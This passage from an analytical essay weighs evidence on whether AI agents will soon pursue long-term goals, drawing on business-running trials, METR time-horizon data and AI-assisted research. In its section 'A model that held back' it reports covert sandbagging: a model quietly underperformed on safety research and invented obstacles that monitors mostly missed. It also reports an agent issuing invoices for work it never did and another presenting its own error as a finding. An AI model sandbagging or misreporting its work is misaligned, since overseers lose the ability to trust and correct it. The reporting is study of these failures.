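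All the models drifted from their goals to some degree, and they drifted more when tasks ran longer and pressure was stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting scaffold did best, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found that agents became more likely to continue patterns in their own history as the context grew, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

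*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same code, concerns agents that take over a history in which the goal has already drifted. It finds that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goal. This matters for agents that stop between runs, since each run starts from whatever the previous one wrote down.

These tests are short compared with the businesses. A history of 100,000 tokens is 0.4% of a typical run of the first Vending-Bench, so near-perfect adherence over that length is weak evidence that an agent would keep to its goal for a year. The tests are still useful because they isolate whether an agent has lost sight of its goal, which in a shop is hard to distinguish from being bad at making a profit.

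### Long projects with a fixed end

Agents have done far better on long projects in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a September 2026 article in Live Science, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

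Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the same month. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so the task was to write out the argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 11 days under one researcher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new model formalised the proof in 30 hours in pre-release tests, almost nine times faster. The two times may not be fully comparable, because a complete formal proof already existed when the new model was tested.

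An agent that writes proofs with a proof checker avoids many of the problems of running a shop. The checker shows at once whether a step is valid, whereas an agent running a shop can wrongly believe that a delivery has arrived. A proved step also stays proved, while a café's bread order has to be right again the next morning. Failed proof attempts use computing time but don't damage the rest of the project. And because many agents can work on separate parts, no single agent has to keep track of the whole project for days.

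These projects show reach, because agents proved minor results that became useful only when others combined them days later. They also show persistence, at least by the group as a whole, which continued through many failed attempts and, unlike NELL, stopped when the job was complete. The agents had some freedom to choose their steps, but people chose the theorems. Even the source of the method for Navier–Stokes is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. For upkeep, the agents depended on OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied all the computing.

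### A model that held back

The agents so far all worked on aims that somebody else had given them, though some did so badly. OpenAI found a different kind of departure from assigned aims in GPT-6 Astra, which it had introduced in *GPT-6 Astra* as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Staff noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research.

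In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI describes testing Astra on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research into new capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, gave it grounds for doubt, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

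The finding is evidence that a model can bring a tendency of its own to a task, meaning one that no user asked for and that works against the user's request. The tendency appeared across many separate tasks, so it did not depend on one agent's notes. It also grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training put it into the weights, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Editing an agent's files could not remove a tendency of this kind.

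A standing aim would have to do more than this. Someone committed to ending a practice looks for opportunities, prepares for them, and gives up other things to succeed later. Astra reacted to a task it had just received, and the test provides no sign that it worked towards anything between tasks or would have left instructions for its later runs. A learned reluctance to do certain kinds of work could produce the same gap without any plan. The association with ethical doubts also does not prove that the doubts caused the drop.

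If Astra had a standing aim rather than a simple reluctance, its behaviour should also change on tasks that seem harmless but would affect the same outcome later. It should accept a worse result now for a better one later, and change its methods when one stopped working. We would expect none of this from a simple reluctance. The evidence so far supports a little self-direction, because the model acted on a concern nobody had raised with it. It does not show that the model formed or revised a long-term aim.

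### Whether an agent can pay its way

In simulation, agents easily cover their computing costs. Andon Labs puts the cost of running GPT-6 Sol for a year of Vending-Bench 2 at $104, and the model turned $500 into $14,428. If the money were real, the profit would have paid for the computing more than 130 times over. GPT-6 Astra cost $810 to run, and its profit would have covered that about 18 times.

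Agents have had much more trouble finding real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours with $350, a computer and unlimited tokens. It made some sensible changes to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447.

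The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours they had spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on purchases, and had earned nothing. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled them all. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half the time. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row, although it still had money and had done nothing to reach its goal.

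A later trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, set firmer rules and used the newest models. In it, AI agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and an email address. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

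| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away a paying customer because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable 5.2 was the only model to sell steadily, mostly funeral programmes and reports for building permits. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,710. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for human-run businesses. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, close to what Fable spent. But the losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

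Few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, so the trial is weak evidence about what the same agents could do in a year. It is better evidence that in late 2026 nobody could simply give a leading model some money and expect it to support itself.

The shop in Project Vend's second phase came closer, since it made a profit in most weeks. But a trading profit is only part of upkeep, and Anthropic's staff chose the shop's models, rebuilt its software and repaired it when it went wrong. Andon Labs' staff might restock the vending machines it had installed in other companies' offices if the agent asked and paid a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Paying people for physical work counts as upkeep, as it does for human shopkeepers. To meet the condition in full, though, an agent would also have to pay for its own computing, notice when its software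 was failing, and find a replacement if its provider withdrew the model. None of the agents in these trials is known to have done all this, or even to have covered its full running costs for long.

### The agents of late 2026 on the four conditions

| System | Reach | Persistence | Self-direction | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agents in Vending-Bench 2 | Weeks, sometimes months | A full simulated year | Chose products and suppliers; the goal was fixed | Only in simulation |
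| Agents running real shops | Days to weeks, with poor planning | Months, with lapses that people corrected | Set policies and prices; often waited for prompts | Some profitable weeks, with people maintaining the system |
| Teams of agents in mathematics | Days | Until the proof was complete | Chose steps; people chose the theorem | None |

*Reach* is partly met. An agent can run a business for a year, but much of that work consists of short cycles, since a case of soda pays for itself within weeks. The best agents also negotiate prices that will hold for months, which requires more foresight. There is no comparable evidence of an agent making a sacrifice for a result several years away.

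*Persistence* has improved the most. Agents meet this requirement on projects where a program can check each step, and nearly meet it in a simulated business. In real shops they meet it only partly, because they still forget their own policies and give in to determined customers.

Agents show little *self-direction*. They now invent businesses, write rules for their staff and choose how to approach a proof, which is far more than NELL's 62 new relations. But they do all of this to serve a goal they were given, and they tend to wait when they have nothing urgent to do. The best sign of greater self-direction is GPT-6 Astra's reluctance, which showed up as unfinished work.

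No agent meets the *upkeep* condition outside simulation. It may be the condition that depends least on the models, because a company could already let an agent keep its earnings and pay its own computing bill. The agent would then have to find enough customers before its money ran out.

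## The case for expecting the gap to close quickly

Between 2025 and late 2026, the best agents went from sometimes abandoning a simulated business over a misread delivery date to running one steadily for a year. The argument that the rest of the gap will close about as fast has four parts. First, the length of tasks that AI can finish is growing exponentially. Second, task length is a good indicator of the ability to pursue long-term goals. Third, the growth will continue or speed up because AI now helps with AI research. Fourth, users and firms will prefer agents that act over tools that only advise, so developers will build and sell such agents.

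### Tasks that keep getting longer

The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks. One of the easiest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of middling difficulty is writing a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). One of the hardest is making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours). METR got most of these times from more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours would count as a two-hour task.

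Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The fit finds two numbers for each agent: h, its 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. With β at 0.86, a typical value, it would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour ones.

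Later measurements use larger sets of tasks, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The GPT-4 figure is from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and the two Claude figures are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The latest figure is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

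| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

From 2019 to early 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The pace then picked up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal puts the doubling time at that point at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared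 with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months.

Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

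### How well anyone can measure a long task

The work-week estimate is much less certain than the 110-minute one, because METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took eight hours or more, up from 14. Models soon solved most of the collection. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of their human completion times are estimates, so the latest horizons depend on those estimates.

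Many of the older times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable timing. METR also counts only successful attempts, although people failed almost half of their attempts at tasks lasting a minute or more, so some recorded times are probably too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

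Random errors in the task lengths have the opposite effect on the best models. They flatten the fitted curve, and if a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. An analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this would cut the best horizons by about 30%, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The doubling time matters more for forecasting than the horizons do, and it is more robust. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would be the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. METR's public data did not allow a test of whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true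 growth would be faster than measured.

The choice of curve is another possible source of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that METR uses a logistic curve because it is convenient, not because anyone has shown that a model's reasoning fails in that way. But when the paper applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, an exponential decay curve (as in Ord's half-life model) ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size.

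Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found a more serious problem with METR's curve. The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a task that took a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the systems than one that took two minutes. A modest improvement could therefore raise a system's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a far larger improvement.

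Nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in that collection. If it is flat there, horizons could grow from a week to a year without AI getting much better, and if it is steep, they could stall even while AI keeps improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far. When they used each system's results on all the tasks to estimate its general ability, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. AI systems have clearly become steadily better at these tasks, but it is uncertain how to convert that improvement into hours of human work.

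Growth could also level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that a plateau is plausible. METR had considered such curves and rejected them, because horizons showed no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. At that stage, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. When the paper appeared, the best horizon was between 5 and 12 hours. There may still be a ceiling, but it would have to be above a work week.

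### Whether longer tasks mean longer goals

METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in an afternoon and then stop.

The hours of work a goal requires also differ from the time it takes to reach it. Getting an oven installed by March may require ten hours of letters and phone calls spread over three months. A model with a 40-hour horizon could probably do the work, but that does not show that it would remember in February to check whether the supplier was still in business.

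Even so, a long horizon is some evidence of persistence. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. By that standard, NELL's years of reading were a long series of short tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

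Kwa and colleagues looked at why a sample of attempts had failed. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is not quite fair because o1 failed mostly at harder tasks, but models seem to have learned to try another method before they learned not to quit.

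Time horizons provide no evidence about whether a system can direct itself or keep itself running, because METR writes the instructions and supplies the computing. A system's ability to complete long assigned tasks can far exceed its ability to direct itself. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a work week, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in Andon Labs' business trial.

METR's tasks are also easier than most jobs in some respects. Each one is self-contained and has a clear test of success, and the recorded time is for someone new to the project. When METR tested issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the software's maintainers did. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon covers work that an experienced team member would finish in two to eight hours.

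The gap may be even wider in everyday use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts these internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

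Someone who expects fast progress can reply that models are worse at messy work but are improving at it at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores on these rose about as quickly as on the less messy ones. If that holds generally, a horizon 33 times shorter is five doublings behind, or only 18 months at the current pace.

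Naam's data count against that reply, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates did, although four months at one company is too little evidence to settle the matter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure, and METR's first tests of judgment were not encouraging. Task length is therefore a reasonable guide to persistence on projects with a clear finish, but a poor one to the rest of what a self-sustained long-term goal requires.

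### AI research done partly by AI

AI could speed up its own development by doing the work of the people who develop it. The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

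Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works through the reasons. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power for training. Suppose that a share s of earlier progress came from better methods, and that computing power keeps growing as before. To double the overall pace, better methods then have to arrive

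(1 + s) / s

times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra arrives at a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the figure needed today to about ten.

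Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Their reports agree closely, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, so they almost certainly do speed people up, but the true multiple could be far from 12.

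Outsiders cannot check most of METR's assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, fits the published scores differently, with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from building a bigger model is not evidence that AI is doing the research, but in this fit progress was still faster after the jump than before it.

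AI assistance also cannot explain the whole fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months. According to Greenblatt's figures, much of the fall had happened by August 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic began. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning in that period, and they can't keep multiplying its share of their computing budgets forever. If AI assistance replaces that source of growth as it fades, the trend may continue instead of speeding up.

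Cotra's calculation also gives a reason for doubt, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to multiply their work by a larger and larger factor just to keep progress at its new pace. It may well do so, since the models are improving too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding covers one company over roughly a year, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still appear later.

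The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. This research group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the superhuman researcher sooner than any other member did, and even he gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

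They used several methods:

| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

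The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would move several dates together. The group's full model had also just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues now attribute to AI. They kept the model and discarded the runs that did not match, though they say they do not yet know why it was wrong. However, the model had predicted too little, as had Cotra's January forecast.

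A superhuman AI researcher is defined by how well it does research, so it might have no long-term goals of its own, and a company could still choose every project. Faster research would help mainly by shortening the time until somebody works out how to train agents on distant results, or how to let them learn safely on the job. Whether anyone then builds agents with self-sustained goals depends on what people want from AI.

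### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on LessWrong that powerful AI did not have to be an agent. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not steer the car. A much more capable system could likewise calculate which action best served some purpose, explain the action and its likely results, and leave the decision to a person. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and thought it would be far safer than an agent and that developers would probably build it first.

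Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, replied in June of that year. He argued that although a driver can judge a route at a glance, nobody could check a plan for curing a disease if it relied on biology people did not yet understand. To produce such a plan, the system would have to search through possible actions and rank them by their consequences, as an agent does. A flaw in its ranking would be dangerous even if a person carried out the plan. The exchange was mostly about safety and did not settle which kind of system people would choose to build.

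Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why agents would outcompete tools. The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a firm that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper, as had already happened in high-speed share trading. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations will learn more than one that passively receives examples. Even a customer who wanted only good advice would therefore prefer an agent.

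Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time. Customers who want a translation, a design or a diagnosis don't need a system with long-term goals. General ability would come from services that could develop new services on request. AI could speed up AI research in this way too, with one system proposing designs, another testing them, and people deciding what to build. On this view, the acceleration at Anthropic need not bring AI any closer to having goals of its own.

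Demand has since supported Branwen's claim that people want AI that acts. ChatGPT became popular in 2022 for answering questions, and a few months later AutoGPT showed how keen users were to have such a model carry out tasks. Since 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have edited and run software directly instead of suggesting lines for a programmer to copy. Branwen's claim about intelligence has also held up fairly well, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks where the model acts and observes the results.

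But these agents mostly do what Drexler described. A person gives a coding agent a task, and it works for minutes or hours and returns the result. Even Anthropic's always-on agents wait for a message or a timer. Firms have good reasons to pay for reach and persistence, since an agent that forgets its project halfway is worth little, but much less reason to pay for one that revises the firm's aims or puts its own running costs ahead of the firm's profits.

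Competition could still push firms further than they intend. A firm that approves its agent's every step is slower than one that approves only the budget, and the next rival may tell its agent only to make money. That agent would have to choose its own specific aims and revise them as conditions change, which is self-direction as defined here, even though a person set the general objective. It would also have to pay its suppliers, including the company that provides its computing. Andon Labs' shops are early experiments with such broad instructions, but so far nobody has shown that an agent left alone in this way makes more money than one that people supervise.

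### From a work week to a work year

At METR's current pace, an AI system would be able to do a year's worth of human work before the end of 2028. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a work week of 40. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6

At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take about 20 months, from November 2026 to the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months each, they would take about 40 months, until early 2030. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated when horizons would reach a work month of 167 hours and got dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, horizons would reach that length around mid-2027.

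The starting point makes little difference, because an error by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time. The pace of doubling and the kind of work matter more.

| Starting point | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, at 50% success | 20 | 40 |
| 17 hours, if METR's figure is 2.3 times too high | 25 | 48 |
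| 8 hours, a rough 80% horizon | 29 | 56 |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's internal work at 80% success | 46 | 90 |

The extrapolation assumes growth stays exponential well beyond any task METR has tested. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, because AI was speeding up research more and more, the 20 months would shrink to about 16. If each took 10% longer, the 20 months would grow to about 26. The bottom row also assumes that AI will improve at everyday work inside a company as fast as it does at METR's tasks, but Naam's figures for June to October contradict this.

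It also assumes that tasks will keep getting harder for AI as the time they take people increases, as they have so far. A year-long project may differ from a week-long one in more than the number of steps. People on year-long projects have to decide whether the original plan still makes sense, and they often learn only months later that an early choice was wrong.

Researchers may be unable to confirm the result when it comes. METR typically uses about four human attempts to time a task, so timing a single 2,000-hour task would take four people a year each, and METR would need many such tasks to draw a curve. By 2028, a claim that AI can do a year's work would probably depend on estimated times, or on what agents had accomplished when given a year's work.

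## The case against expecting it to close quickly

The most common argument against fast progress is that AI improves fastest where a program can check the result at once, and long-term goals seldom allow such checks. It is hard to train an AI system to do a year's work when it is hard to confirm that the work has been done. Sceptics also argue that skill at tasks does not amount to having intentions, that shortages or slow institutions will hold AI back, and that people have often predicted autonomous machines too early. Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others.

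### Work that a program cannot check

Reinforcement learning works well on code because a program can test each attempt. Developers have no such test for whether a model chose a promising research topic or a good street for a bakery. If recent gains come mostly from tasks that can be tested this way and carry over poorly to others, a model could do a week's programming and still be bad at judging what to work on for the next five years.

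METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, though. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design could presumably clear that bar and still not be good enough for METR to use.

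Models are also poor at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident in their preferences. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

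The same unevenness appears in assessments of whether AI can automate AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate that research. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

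### Epoch AI's office work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three failed attempts to automate work done at Epoch AI. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, picked three tasks that people at the organization had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after about forty comments, had so many small faults that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

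By October Epoch had expanded this into a regular evaluation covering five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all the standards, and it would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee.

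One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be especially damaging in a long project. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery will base the next month's work on it, and no test program will detect the error.

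*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models. None met the employee standard, even though the two named in the title rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

These results make progress look slower than it is in one respect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff use AI for it. A test that drops each task once models master it will always show models failing at what remains. The evaluation also doesn't measure the rate of improvement from February to October, because the tasks changed.

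### Worse, or improving more slowly?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the best reply. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

A fair amount of evidence supports this. Redwood Research collected more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, had experts score them, and compares models' scores with the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and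 animation, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better.

A calculation from Epoch AI's figures also supports Todd. In February, models' time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so this skill was about three years behind. However, Naam's figures for OpenAI are evidence against his view, and Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Someone who has to choose their own long-term aims needs at least research taste and conceptual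 reasoning.

Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer. For long-term goals, that delay is most of the problem. An expert can grade a legal memo in an hour, even if the grade depends on taste, but nobody can grade a five-year plan by its results until five years have passed. A developer could set a thousand agents to run a thousand businesses at once, but would have to wait for the results before correcting the model and trying again. It can repeat that cycle 365 times a year with tasks that last a day, but only once with tasks that last a year.

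Agents might complete long projects by dividing them into short ones. Cotra observes that hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing a small bug is an hour long. Software projects that take many months can mostly be divided into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, "manager" agents might divide up projects of any size and keep good enough records that no agent had to understand the whole project. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months.

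Agents also got through a simulated year of trading in Vending-Bench 2, where they see sales figures every day. That kind of persistence evidently does not require training on thousands of real years. The argument about checking is therefore much stronger against goals whose success is visible only at the end than against long goals in general.

### Skill without intent

In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, published an essay called *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*. Several public figures had warned about malevolent AI that year, but Brooks thought there was no need to worry about it for at least a few hundred years.

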